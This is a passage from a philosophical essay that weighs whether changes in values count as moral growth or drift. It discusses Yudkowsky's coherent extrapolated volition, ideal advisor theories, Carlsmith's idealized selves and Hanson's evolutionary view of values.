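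The word "coherent" means that the machine should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few people strongly oppose them, because everybody would have to live with the result. The strength of wishes also counts, so a firm, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky considered granting each individual's wishes separately, but rejected this as a starting point because people would have no way to undo it or redesign the rules between them. A collective procedure could still decide to hand power to individuals. He also worried about infants, who at six months have no wish to grow into adults.

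Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes rest on factual errors or poor thinking, which the extrapolation would remove. Hatreds tend to cancel out because each side wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But he did not assume that humanity would share any wishes, and he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if it didn't. He later stressed that "coherent" in the name only describes which wishes the AI should act on, without implying that people will agree.

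A LessWrong post, *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, argues that the proposal's two parts, coherence and extrapolation, conflict because people may differ more as they develop toward the selves they wish to be. One commenter suggested finding out what humanity agrees on first and extrapolating afterwards. The extrapolation would then start from any prejudice that most people share today.

Two days after writing the paper, Yudkowsky declared it obsolete because he had noticed that he had confused a procedure for choosing a future with a future he would like to live in. He meant CEV as the procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could then replace, and he added that he might scrap the idea altogether in 2005. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes using CEV with an extremely advanced AI only if its builders are extremely confident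 that they can make it pursue so complicated a goal. These doubts are about engineering and don't count against CEV as a description of what it would mean for values to change for the better.

### Endorsing the process and endorsing the result

Reflective endorsement can be used to test for growth in two ways. A change in values passes the process test if the people who held the earlier values would, on reflection, approve of how it happened, and it passes the outcome test if they would approve of the values that result. The woman who grows more patient while nursing her mother passes both tests, and the nurse who takes the pill fails both.

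*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a case in which the two tests give different results. Someone who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. If she approves of reading honest books and letting them change her, the change passes the process test. She does not approve of becoming an egoist, so it fails the outcome test. If she reads the novel, she will say it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she will say she escaped a kind of brainwashing. Carlsmith asks which view is true and does not find an answer.

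The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a jealous husband wishes he trusted his wife, and she secretly puts a drug in his coffee that makes him trust her. He would welcome the result but might never forgive the method if he found out.

Neither test is safe to use alone. The outcome test doesn't count a change as growth if the person would have rejected the new value after thinking about it with her old outlook, but some changes may make sense only to people who have already made them. The process test protects us only from methods we know to distrust, and novels are not among them. CEV is mostly a process test, since Yudkowsky specifies how people would think and leaves their conclusions open. He also considered adding an outcome test at the end, called the Last Judge. A tolerant, broad-minded person would look at the future the machine had planned and answer only yes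 or no. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this idea and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future.

### Would slaveholders endorse our values?

Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. Some abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but interracial marriage would disgust most of them and might make them wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. Other citizens would be furious that federal law had forced every state to give the same answer on whether black people were people. A Last Judge from 1800 would probably have vetoed the America of 2000. Yudkowsky concludes that, because things will get better, something about our own future is certain to horrify us.

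But these are first reactions, and the outcome test concerns what people would think on reflection. Much of the case for slavery rested on false beliefs, such as that black people could not govern themselves. A planter who sincerely relied on those beliefs would lose his justification on learning the truth, much as Fred changes boxes. Thomas Jefferson needed no new facts to condemn slavery, which he called a moral depravity even as he kept hundreds of people enslaved. If he had been more the person he wished he were, he would presumably have freed them. It is much less clear that he would have accepted them as fellow citizens.

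Suppose a planter has every fact right and has heard every existing argument, but has no wish to be kinder. He wants cheap cotton and does not mind how much other people suffer for it. Perhaps some further argument would move him, but nobody can show that it would. By his standards, abolition was value drift. Carlsmith admits that anyone who bases value on idealized attitudes must allow that some people could pursue horrible aims without making a mistake by their own standards.

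Calling a change in values "drift" does not mean we should regret it. The word describes how later values look from the standpoint of earlier ones, and the earlier ones can be terrible. The people the planter enslaved were also part of his society, and nobody had to persuade them that they should be free. Anyone who asks whether a slaveholding society would endorse our values therefore has to decide whose opinions to count, and how much.

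If we can dismiss the planter's objections, our successors might dismiss ours. Someone who rejects alien values because we would not endorse them has to accept that the planter could have rejected our values for the same reason. She might accept this because she thinks everyone has reason to protect what they care about. Or she might say that our values are better than the planter's, but then she needs a standard other than endorsement and some evidence that history has moved toward it. On either view, our successors have not necessarily gone wrong just because we would not endorse their values.

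### The same arguments in a different order

Both tests depend on what people would think on reflection, but reflection might lead to more than one conclusion. Suppose Ruth eats meat, has never thought much about it, and then hears two arguments. The first is that pigs are about as clever as small children, so if it is wrong to hurt a child for the sake of a meal, it is wrong to hurt a pig. The second is that pity for helpless-looking animals is a by-product of an instinct for looking after babies, and that she should not trust it where animals are concerned.

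If Ruth hears the argument about children first, she gives up meat, volunteers at an animal sanctuary and becomes very fond of pigs. When she later learns that her pity comes from an instinct, she answers that many good things began as accidents. If she learns about the instinct first, she comes to discount her pity for animals, and the comparison with children later seems to her like a trick that exploits it. Both versions of Ruth have heard the same arguments, and each can explain why she thinks the other is mistaken.

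On questions of fact, the order in which someone considers the evidence need not affect her conclusion. Suppose Ruth thinks rain and no rain equally likely. One piece of evidence is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't, and another, independent piece is half as likely. She multiplies her odds of rain by 4 and by ½, in either order, and ends at 2 to 1.

Ruth's concern for pigs may not follow any such rule. Suppose it starts at a score of 10. Suppose also that the argument about children doubles any concern of 10 or more and has no effect on a weaker one, while the argument about instinct halves any concern below 20 and has no effect on a stronger one. If she hears about children first, her concern rises from 10 to 20, and the argument about instinct then has no effect. If she hears about instinct first, her concern falls from 10 to 5, and the argument about children then has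 no effect. Hearing both arguments again widens the gap, with her concern reaching 40 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

Yudkowsky would say that Ruth's volition has a large spread, and that the machine should leave her options open. That is sensible advice for a machine, but it doesn't settle whether giving up meat was growth. A more hopeful reply is that enough reflection would lead the two Ruths to the same values. Each could learn that she might have become the other, spend a year with her, and look for something both had missed. Carlsmith grants that such convergence would be convenient and may happen, but he has no argument that it must.

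### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had discussed ideas similar to CEV long before 2004. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is whatever he would want now if he accurately foresaw the results of every choice open to him. Peter Railton published a refined version in 1986. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want his actual self to want if he looked at his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

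In Railton's version, the informed self advises the original person, because what it wants for itself may be of no use to her. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise her to do so. The philosopher Connie Rosati named such accounts ideal advisor theories. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that CEV for humanity may require something like an ideal advisor for each individual, in which case it would have the same problems as these theories.

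Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the ideal advisor approach is unworkable, partly because each person has too many advisors. A woman's outlook at twenty differs from her outlook at sixty, so she has a different informed self for each age, and they may disagree about whether she should have children. Muehlhauser and Williamson answer with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of her, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and make trades. One reader objected that nobody regards voting as the final answer to conflicts between people, so it is unclear why it should be the answer within one person. But Muehlhauser and Williamson have a fair defence. Ideal advisor theorists want a definition of what is good for someone, which has to be right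 in every case. CEV is only a method for finding out what is good for someone, so it can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

Sobel also argues that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave us unfit to judge another. Rosati contrasts a life of close sympathy for others with a life of determined obtuseness. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she thinks an advisor who fully appreciated both would be too changeable to have a personality of its own that could prefer either. Sobel considers an amnesia solution, in which the advisor lives one life, forgets it, goes on to the next and recovers all the memories at the end. But a life may look different in memory, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad.

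Each member of the parliament lives only one life, so none needs amnesia, but each may misjudge the lives they have not lived. Yudkowsky, in the comments, doubted that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin a great idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would judge the possible lives by his present values, including how much he cares about satisfying desires he does not have yet. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, leans the other way, holding that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it.

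Bykvist's rule works for an eighteen-year-old who despises the quiet life she will love at fifty, and Yudkowsky's works for the heroin addict. Bykvist also asks only how good a life is for the person who lives it. A successor's life may go very well by that measure even if nobody today could endorse the successor's values.

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor used to perfection might see the ordinary person's life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament does not clearly avoid this. Yudkowsky suspected that the problem comes from a known human tendency to judge gains and losses relative to one's current position, and to feel losses at least twice as strongly as gains. Such judgments contradict one another, so a usable advisor would already have replaced them with a consistent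 ranking, and would no longer see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. Another reader thought that an advisor who knew how to reach perfection would recommend raising the person to that level.

Rosati also worries that the advisor may be a stranger to the person being advised. She argues that what is good for a person has to connect with what that person cares about. A tactless woman's advisor needs empathy to grasp how she hurts her friends. If the woman lacks that empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order the chocolate pie. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates her. The advisor's empathy is therefore less foreign than it looks if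 the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, but the reply fails if she is proud of her bluntness. Norlin suggests limiting the advisor to what the person herself is capable of knowing, which keeps the advisor recognisable but limits how far anyone can grow.

Shemmer also raises a problem with the informed self's motives. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn something about John, but nothing about what is good for the neighbour. An informed self whose goals have changed could likewise want things for you that serve its own ends. We cannot simply require it to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for you, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

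Shemmer proposes a weaker safeguard, under which the advisor should recommend only what it could in principle justify to someone you have good reason to trust. Suppose your informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. From its new standpoint you ought to convert too, but from yours that would be unreasonable, so it should not tell you to. Shemmer thinks even the best version of Railton's theory falls short of our ordinary idea of well-being. The safeguard is still attractive as a test of value change because it allows people to grow into values they cannot yet appreciate, provided someone they trust could see the point.

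### Which idealized self?

Carlsmith had more or less accepted what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. His difficulty is choosing the process. A paperclip maximiser might have a line of code that specifies its goal, so an engineer could make it cleverer and check that the line had not changed. Human brains have no such line, and on this theory our values just are whatever the right process would produce, so we cannot find that process by checking that it leaves our values intact.

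Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants a world full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light around in enormously complex patterns. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal except to say that it is a bit like happiness and has something in common with abstract jazz. The machines are probably not conscious. Carlsmith feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake. In Yudkowsky's terms, Galaxy Joe's wish is a long-distance volition. Carlsmith cannot tell whether he is hearing from his own wiser self or from something as alien as a paperclip maximiser.

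Carlsmith argues that more information will not help. If no single fact about the world can tell you what to want for its own sake, all the facts together cannot either. We could let people's present opinions decide how to idealize those people, but the opinions conflict and may be mistaken. We could instead use the opinions they would have after idealization, but that is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Carlsmith adds that almost any process would be approved by the people it produced. Someone who brainwashed you into loving paperclips could make sure that you remembered it as a moment of insight.

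The philosopher David Enoch raised a related doubt in 2005, which a commenter quotes at length under *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post on Sobel's critics and defenders. If our attitudes create value, it is hard to see why we should improve them first. We have a reason to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. One answer is that people can be wrong about the things they want, whether or not there are independent truths about value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. She is mistaken about the marriage, and she would want to know. This answer is less helpful in the case of Galaxy Joe, who has not pointed out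 any particular fact that Carlsmith got wrong.

Carlsmith's best defence of the theory is that our possible idealized selves may agree on a lot, even if they never agree on everything. Hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so by our own standard it would be a mistake to do so. A reader of the essay suggested an approach that Carlsmith thought reasonable, in which people change in small steps and those at each stage approve the next. They could begin with changes that nearly anyone would accept, such as removing the risk of extinction, and leave the harder choices to the wiser people who resulted.

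But people can approve of each change in values without approving of the end result. Each generation of a family might be happy with its children's values, while the newest members would appal their great-great-grandparents. In Hanson's picture of the future, minds change gradually as they inherit content from their predecessors. Such a process could satisfy every parent along the way and still produce values that none of us would endorse.

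Carlsmith doubts that there is a true self for us to discover. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend need not obey that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can still decide how to respond to it. If Carlsmith is right, whether some changes count as growth is partly up to us, and information alone cannot settle it.

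### Whose reflection counts?

A change in values does not count as moral growth just because the successors who hold the new values approve of them. If it did, a shift to any durable set of values would count as growth, including a shift to those of a paperclip maximiser that had killed everyone for the iron in their blood.

Yudkowsky gave the decision to the people alive at the time, then about six billion. He defended this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build such a machine and honestly feared making a terrible mistake. He would advise them to consult the whole of humanity rather than trust their present opinions. They would give him the same advice, since they could not expect him to consult only Muslims. Rivals might settle on an inclusive procedure for this reason, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that choosing it was not neutral. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity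 is still a decision," he wrote. Hanson made a related point to him four years later, that even very meta loves are loves.

It is not obvious that only human values should count. A reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson asked why our species was a more relevant category than a narrower one, such as white people, or a broader one, such as mammals. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to include chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees would have no say. Successors who do not exist yet are in much the same position.

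Humanity might also fail to become kinder through reflection. Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that only 20 per cent of people cared about being nice. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it, and he admitted that CEV as he understood it did not rule this out. His safeguards were the Last Judge and the programmers' freedom to switch the machine off and try a different starting point, perhaps three times in all. Someone who relies on these is trusting the judge's values as well as humanity's. Carlsmith observes elsewhere that distrust of what AIs would want on reflection easily extends to what other humans would want.

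### What the test can settle

The two tests work best when the new values differ slightly or moderately from the old ones. If a change of values depends on a false belief, a drug or a deception, and the person would reject it once she understood what had happened, we can call it drift with some confidence. If she would accept it after an explanation she could follow, and approves of how she came to hear that explanation, we can call it growth. Hanson's ems, who mind death less because recent copies of them survive, might well pass, since many people today can follow the reasoning and some already agree. The minds that fill a galaxy with iron atoms fail, as far as anyone can tell, because nobody knows what explanation would persuade us. Galaxy Joe's machines and Ruth's pigs are harder to judge, because the answer depends on which way of reflecting we trust, and we have no neutral way to choose.

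Even when we would clearly reject a change in values, our rejection doesn't show how bad the change is. Suppose our descendants lose all interest in music and take up some pastime that would bore us, or suppose they come to enjoy cruelty. We might reject both changes just as firmly after the same amount of thought. To explain why the cruelty is so much worse, we would have to discuss music and cruelty themselves. Hanson could agree with Yudkowsky about which values we would refuse to endorse, and still think that most of the changes ahead will be more like losing music.

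## What follows from Hanson's view that values are products of evolution?

Hanson starts with the origin of our values. He thinks we have them because the genes and cultures that carried them outlasted their rivals, and he expects the same competition to shape whatever our successors want. The test of reflective endorsement instead starts from the values people already have, whatever their origin.

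### From genes to culture

Hanson (2023) says in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* that most people absorb the values of their culture and mix them with an inherited temperament, their own experiences and perhaps some thought. The culture itself has survived competition with others. A people whose customs help it feed itself and raise children will grow, and its neighbours may copy those customs. Copying can spread a custom within a lifetime, while a useful gene takes many generations to spread, so human values can change much faster than those of other animals.

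*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases an example Hanson gave to the AI researcher Katja Grace. When foragers became farmers, new pressures favoured obedience and hierarchy, and "farmer values" replaced "forager values". Wealth has since eased those pressures. People still behave like farmers at work, where they obey their bosses, but at home they have returned to a forager's taste for travel, art and sexual freedom. These changes didn't require anyone to win an argument, and Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that arguments seldom change values much.

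Grace suspected that only people's methods had changed, and that they had always wanted the same basic things, such as happiness. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people can't tell which of their goals are basic. For example, we don't know whether we want profits so that others will like us, or want others to like us so that we can make profits. That seems true of most people, but it weakens Hanson's case as well as Grace's, because if nobody can tell which goals are basic, nobody can show that farming changed them.

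Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would endorse our values on reflection. He said that much ancient worship was a practical bargain, and that someone who prayed to Apollo for results would stop if they learned there was no practical reason to pray. Hanson replied that attitudes to marriage, children, war and death rarely feel practical to the people who hold them. A Roman who honoured his ancestors because he thought they deserved it would still mind the loss of the custom, even if he heard that it was no longer useful.

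### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that further evolution will produce minds that want descendants directly and know that they do. He calls this "one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions I know". He reasons that natural selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves the most descendants in the long run. In its usual surroundings, such a creature behaves as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants. Humans manage this through a jumble of habits and desires that they poorly understand, which is unreliable when surroundings change. For example, wanting sex was a dependable way to have children until contraception. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to get them anywhere.

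In his earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, on how evolution produced human desires, Yudkowsky also accepts that a creature could in principle have reproduction as its only explicit goal and work out everything else from that, including when to be curious. Natural selection never produced such a creature because it doesn't plan as a programmer does, so we are curious without being aware of any further reason to be. Hanson largely agrees with this account of the past, and adds that if selection continues, it will probably produce creatures that explicitly aim to reproduce.

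Hanson thinks the forecast holds for both artificial and biological minds, under almost any government. If a world state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing it. If communities reproduced as units, selection would favour communities that spread. He allows that there may be several stable outcomes, some of which happen to serve other values too, but he doubts that anyone could maintain such an outcome for long.

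Hanson's view makes Yudkowsky's 2008 question about what good the future would contain if almost nobody valued what is good more pressing. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson dismissed the paperclip maximiser as a cartoon because he could imagine no evolutionary setting that would favour one. He is probably right about paperclips, which do nothing to help their maker spread. But a mind that fills the galaxies with copies of itself does have an evolutionary advantage, and many people would find those galaxies as empty of value as galaxies full of paperclips.

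Hanson thinks such minds would keep many of our values because they are useful. AIs will probably want others to like them, he told Grace, for much the same reasons that we do. The values most at risk are what biologists call spandrels, by-products that selection never favoured for their own sake. When Grace asked about conscious enjoyment, Hanson guessed that customers would pay at least 5 per cent more for an assistant or a cook that had experiences, which would give manufacturers a reason to make conscious ones. Grace thought that some people might prefer servants with no inner life. If she is right, the market would also select against conscious enjoyment, which she most wanted to keep.

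### A model with two types

Selection can be strong even when the advantage is slight. Suppose that half of a population, the Growers, cares most about having descendants, and the other half, the Players, cares most about music. Each type passes on its values unchanged, and the Growers multiply 2 per cent faster per generation. After *n* generations there are 1.02ⁿ Growers for every Player.

| Generations | Growers for each Player | Growers' share of the population |
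|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 35 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 88% |
| 350 | about 1,020 | 99.9% |

The Players become a small minority even if nobody attacks them or talks them out of anything. If the population stays at a million, their number falls from 500,000 to about 1,000 in 350 generations. If everyone has room to multiply and the Players grow by 1 per cent a generation, their number increases more than thirtyfold over the same period, but they still end up as only one person in a thousand.

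Hanson warns people who care little about reproduction that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". That should worry someone who wants the world to be mostly musical, but someone who only wants there to be a great deal of music might be happy with a growing universe in which Players are rare. The model gives no basis for choosing between these two goals.

The forecast also assumes that growth rates stay constant and that children stay in their parents' group, and either assumption may fail. If conditions changed after 100 generations and the Players began to multiply 2 per cent faster, the two types would be level again at generation 200. If 2 per cent of the Growers' children took up music in each generation, the Growers would slowly lose ground, because 1.02 × 0.98 is slightly less than 1. A commenter on Overcoming Bias raised a similar doubt about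 the claim that groups like the Amish, American Christians with very large families, would take over the world, calling it a naive extrapolation that would fail within decades. Hanson's general point still holds, since he can count such conversion as part of the competition, but these possibilities make it much harder to predict which groups will win.

Even a perfect forecast would not settle the moral question. Suppose the Growers enjoy cruelty, and for some reason cruelty helps them multiply. The figures in the table would stay the same, but nobody would take them as a reason to become cruel.

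### Winning as a person's core value

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson nevertheless considers making success in the competition his own deepest value. He begins by arguing that our values are detailed enough for the situations we usually meet, but that a person choosing between two random possible worlds would hardly know what to do. To work out what we want in such cases, we can consult our past actions, our intuitions about outcomes, principles that roughly fit both, and theories about what made us the way we are. All of these involve treating some of our past choices as mistakes, much as a scientist fitting a smooth curve to scattered measurements treats some of the variation as noise.

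Hanson asks which influences on us we should keep and which we should discard as noise. At one extreme, a person could embrace every accident that shaped her choices, even the order in which she saw the options. At the other, she could see herself as the product of a long contest among genes and memes (ideas and habits that spread by copying), and treat everything else about herself as a guess at how to win it. She would then drop any value that turned out not to help her descendants. Most people stand between these extremes. Hanson finds no principle for deciding where to stand, but he finds the first extreme hard to accept and feels pushed toward the second.

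He described the same discomfort to Grace using music as an example. You might accept losing a song as long as people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop as long as they still liked music, and losing music as long as they enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. It bothered him that no principle determines where to stop.

The lack of a principle for choosing a middle position is a weak reason to choose an extreme. Parents can't derive the right age for a child to walk to school alone, but they still pick one between the extremes. One reader of the post made the related point that a person could admit her values were accidents of time and place and still apply them to the far future. The reader argued that unless there are objective moral facts, people can only choose an answer, because there is none to discover.

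Another reader tested this view by comparing two futures. In one, your descendants are small, mindless rodents that have spread across the galaxy aboard alien spaceships. In the other, they are intelligent people, far fewer in number, whom the aliens confine to Earth. The rodents have won if we count descendants, yet almost everybody would choose the people. Hanson could answer that he counts memes as well as genes, and that rodents would carry none of his ideas. That is a good answer to this case, but he would still have to decide how much a meme is worth compared with a gene, and how much different descendants count. He mentions some such questions in *On Evolved Values* and calls them details, but they look more like the questions about value that the appeal to winning was supposed to settle.

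### Cultural drift

The world since 2008 has troubled Hanson a great deal, which suggests that he does object to some changes in values. His index, *My Culture Posts*, lists more than forty posts for 2024 alone, with titles such as "Beware Moral Fashion" and "Humanity's Sports Car Has Broken Steering". That year he said at Manifest, a forecasting conference, that he was scared and that there would be "hell to pay".

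*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs the talk. Selection between species does more to keep life well adapted than selection within a species, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and most change now happens within the few that remain. There is also less war and famine to eliminate cultures that are poorly adapted.

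If a hundred isolated valleys each have their own customs, and the people of one decide that storing grain is undignified, they starve in the first bad winter while the other ninety-nine valleys carry on. If all the valleys follow the same fashions, they may all stop storing grain, and the change will look like progress until the bad winter comes. Hanson believes something like this is happening now. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he worries that our norms are changing fast and that reason isn't the main cause.

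A custom can also spread for a while even as it undermines the people who spread it. Hanson uses the colour purple as an example in *On Evolved Values*. Suppose you make purple more popular each year, but people with your other traits are having fewer children than their rivals. Purple will keep spreading until people like you become scarce, and then it will probably decline. By the same reasoning, an idea's success across the modern world is no sign that it will last.

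Hanson writes about this as a personal loss. In "Betrayed By Culture", quoted in Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that his culture's songs, festivals and stories bring tears to his eyes, but that he now sees the culture as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift". He writes that he will stay loyal to the people he loves but not to his culture's key norms. He was still worried about the problem in October 2026, when his Overcoming Bias post "Directed Culture Trials" opened with a warning that civilizations may go on rising and falling until we find a way to adapt without mass death and fragmentation.

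In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson to name a change he would reject. Hanson's later posts provide one, a change that leaves a civilization unable to sustain itself, however much its people approve of it.

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast series called Worthy Successor, asks his guests what kinds of minds deserve to steer the future after us. In his interview, titled *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilizations robust, and that without a radical change of course our world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it. The "must" in the title could be a prediction, which would be close to a truism, since anything that fails to adapt won't survive to succeed us. It could also be a requirement that a successor has to meet before we should be glad of it. That reading needs an argument, and adaptiveness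 can't be the only requirement, because the cruel Growers would meet it.

### Why Hanson avoids moral premises

Hanson seldom offers a moral argument for his conclusions. In *Efficient Isn't Moral* he describes economic efficiency as a tool for finding deals that get everyone more of what they want, and says it is poorly suited to achieving moral outcomes, except where these coincide with what people want. He thinks economists should advise people on that basis, an approach he calls "dealism". In another post he notes that there are many ways to argue that this practice is ethically good, but he makes no such argument. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* he says that people overstate how much they care about morality compared with the other things they want.

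Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan suspects, in *The Deal Delusion*, that Hanson is a dealist for moral reasons after all, because he thinks it is right to keep agreements, wrong to fight someone who offers a reasonable deal, and worst of all to be conventional and stubborn. Caplan is guessing at a motive, but he is right that advice about getting what people want is not neutral. An adviser who helps a cruel landlord and a frightened tenant reach a deal, for example, has already decided to take the landlord's wants seriously.

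Hanson may not disagree. In a comment under one of his posts, someone who appears to be Hanson replying to a critic says he has moral views but finds them hard to defend, so he prefers to argue from more secure premises where he can. This policy about how to argue is compatible with moral realism, with anti-realism and with having no opinion on which is true.

### "Neo Social Darwinism" and the open question

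In his post *Neo Social Darwinism* (2024), Hanson tries to defend part of social Darwinism. Social Darwinists held that people should take part in the struggle for existence and promote it, and their critics associate them with race laws, forced sterilization and the Nazis. Hanson's claim is narrower. He argues that people who want something to flourish long after they die have to promote something now that will last or lead to something that lasts. Because natural selection is our main theory of what lasts, he argues, they should learn from it.

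Suppose a woman wants people to sing her village's songs in three hundred years. She could teach her grandchildren or found a choir, but the grandchildren need children of their own and the choir needs to keep recruiting. Whatever she thinks of evolution, her plan depends on what survives and gets copied. Hanson adds that the people most likely to want the songs later will be people like her, so one way to preserve the songs is to make sure there are more such people.

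Hanson denies that the theory obviously recommends war or genocide. Aggressors invite retaliation, their victims might have made better allies, and a culture can gain from keeping its principles even when breaking them looks profitable. But he admits he can't guarantee that the theory will never recommend such things. He compares it to supply and demand, which an economist can use without endorsing any policy.

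Hanson also mentions the old charge that social Darwinists commit the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined the term, and in 1903 he accused Herbert Spencer of inferring that some conduct is better because it is more evolved. Hanson replies in one sentence that this charge counts no more against social Darwinism than against any other concrete claim about where moral value lies. A comment in the thread, again probably his, explains that we can ask Moore's open question about the greatest happiness of the greatest number as well as about evolutionary success, so Darwinists have no more reason than utilitarians to give up their view because of it.

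Hanson is right about Moore's argument, which concerns what "good" means. A social Darwinist need not say that "good" means "likely to survive", just as a utilitarian need not say that it means "pleasant". But most of the readers who objected wanted a reason to care. A utilitarian who is asked why happiness matters can point to a child in pain, and most people will see why she wants the pain to stop. It is much less clear what a social Darwinist could point to if asked why survival matters. One reader compared Hanson's position to defending price controls on the ground that they are popular and will therefore win. But a policy can win without being a good idea, and we debate policy because we can sometimes prevent what would otherwise happen. A commenter on a related post wrote that natural selection is death, and that remembering that death exists "doesn't mean that you're taking its side".

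Hanson also argues that it is harder to believe morals are independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals arising from its cultural evolution. Another reader replied that this confuses a theory with the way people arrive at it. Cultural evolution also gave us physics, and the planets don't depend on cultural evolution. So the origins of a belief don't settle whether it is true, and Hanson's argument doesn't establish that there is no moral truth. A realist still has the separate problem of explaining why a competition for survival would lead people toward that truth.

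Hanson's best defence is that his argument is about the means to ends people already have. *Darwin Meets Socrates*, in Philosophy Now, points out that facts about evolution can support a conclusion about what we ought to do if we add a premise about what we ought to want. Hanson leaves that premise to the reader. The woman already wants the songs to survive, and he only tells her how to achieve that. He doesn't infer what ought to be from what is, so the objection fails against the claim he actually defends.

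With this defence, the theory gives no guidance on what to want and no grounds for ruling out Yudkowsky's plan. Yudkowsky wants a future that is good by human standards, and Hanson's advice to him would be to find something that can last and will promote that future. A machine powerful enough to end the competition would do that, if anyone could build it safely. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson acknowledges that stopping evolution is the only way out he can see. He rejects it because it would need a strong government over the whole of civilization, would work only until we met expansionist aliens, and might leave us clinging to our old values as we slowly rotted. These objections concern the plan's feasibility and drawbacks, and the theory of selection doesn't make them decisive.

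Pursuing a means can also displace the end it was meant to serve. If a village choir can keep recruiting only by switching to pop songs, it will last, but without the village's songs. Hanson predicts that evolutionary considerations will so pervade people's plans that evolving well will come to seem like an ultimate goal, since people are bad at telling powerful means from final ends. He presents this as an observation about anyone who adopts the theory, but it looks like a danger, and he may have confused means with ends in this way himself.

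### Description, standard or process

Some readers take Hanson to be only describing what will happen. He encouraged this reading in 2008, when he said that his vision was of a universe as it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using evolution to explain moral beliefs from using it to decide what is right. Much of Hanson's work belongs to the first project, but feeling betrayed by the results involves judging them as well as describing them.

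He might instead value the process of free competition and accept whatever it produces. Much of what he said to Grace fits this. He would prefer an expanding future full of descendants with very strange values to one in which humanity stays in the solar system, keeps its descendants under control and slowly decays. He asked why we shouldn't let our descendants choose what they become, as we do, and pointed out that engineers in 1960 would have done harm by dictating what all later computers could be like. His fear of cultural drift doesn't fit, though. If our civilization collapses and a more adaptive one replaces it, the competition has worked as it should, so someone who cared only about the process would have no reason to be afraid.

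Hanson is best read as using adaptiveness as a standard of value and applying it to his own line of descent, which includes ideas and institutions as well as genes. This reading explains why he can accept descendants who care little about death, provided that they thrive. It also explains why he is alarmed both by a civilization that stops changing and by one that drifts, since he expects either to decline. He holds this view tentatively. In 2023 he was only "tempted" by it, and in 2024 he defended adaptiveness only as a means to whatever a person wants. But he gives no other standard for judging distant futures, and he uses this one in most of what he has written since.

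Hanson's standard is largely self-regarding because it measures how we and our heirs fare, while Yudkowsky's is about what the world contains. Suppose that minds descended from ours fill a million galaxies and want nothing except more of themselves. We have won by Hanson's standard but lost nearly everything by Yudkowsky's. Suppose instead that our line dies out and unrelated aliens, who happen to be kind and love music, settle the same galaxies. Yudkowsky could count that as a fairly good outcome, but Hanson's standard gives no reason to do so.

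## Do successors' values matter if they trade and keep the law?

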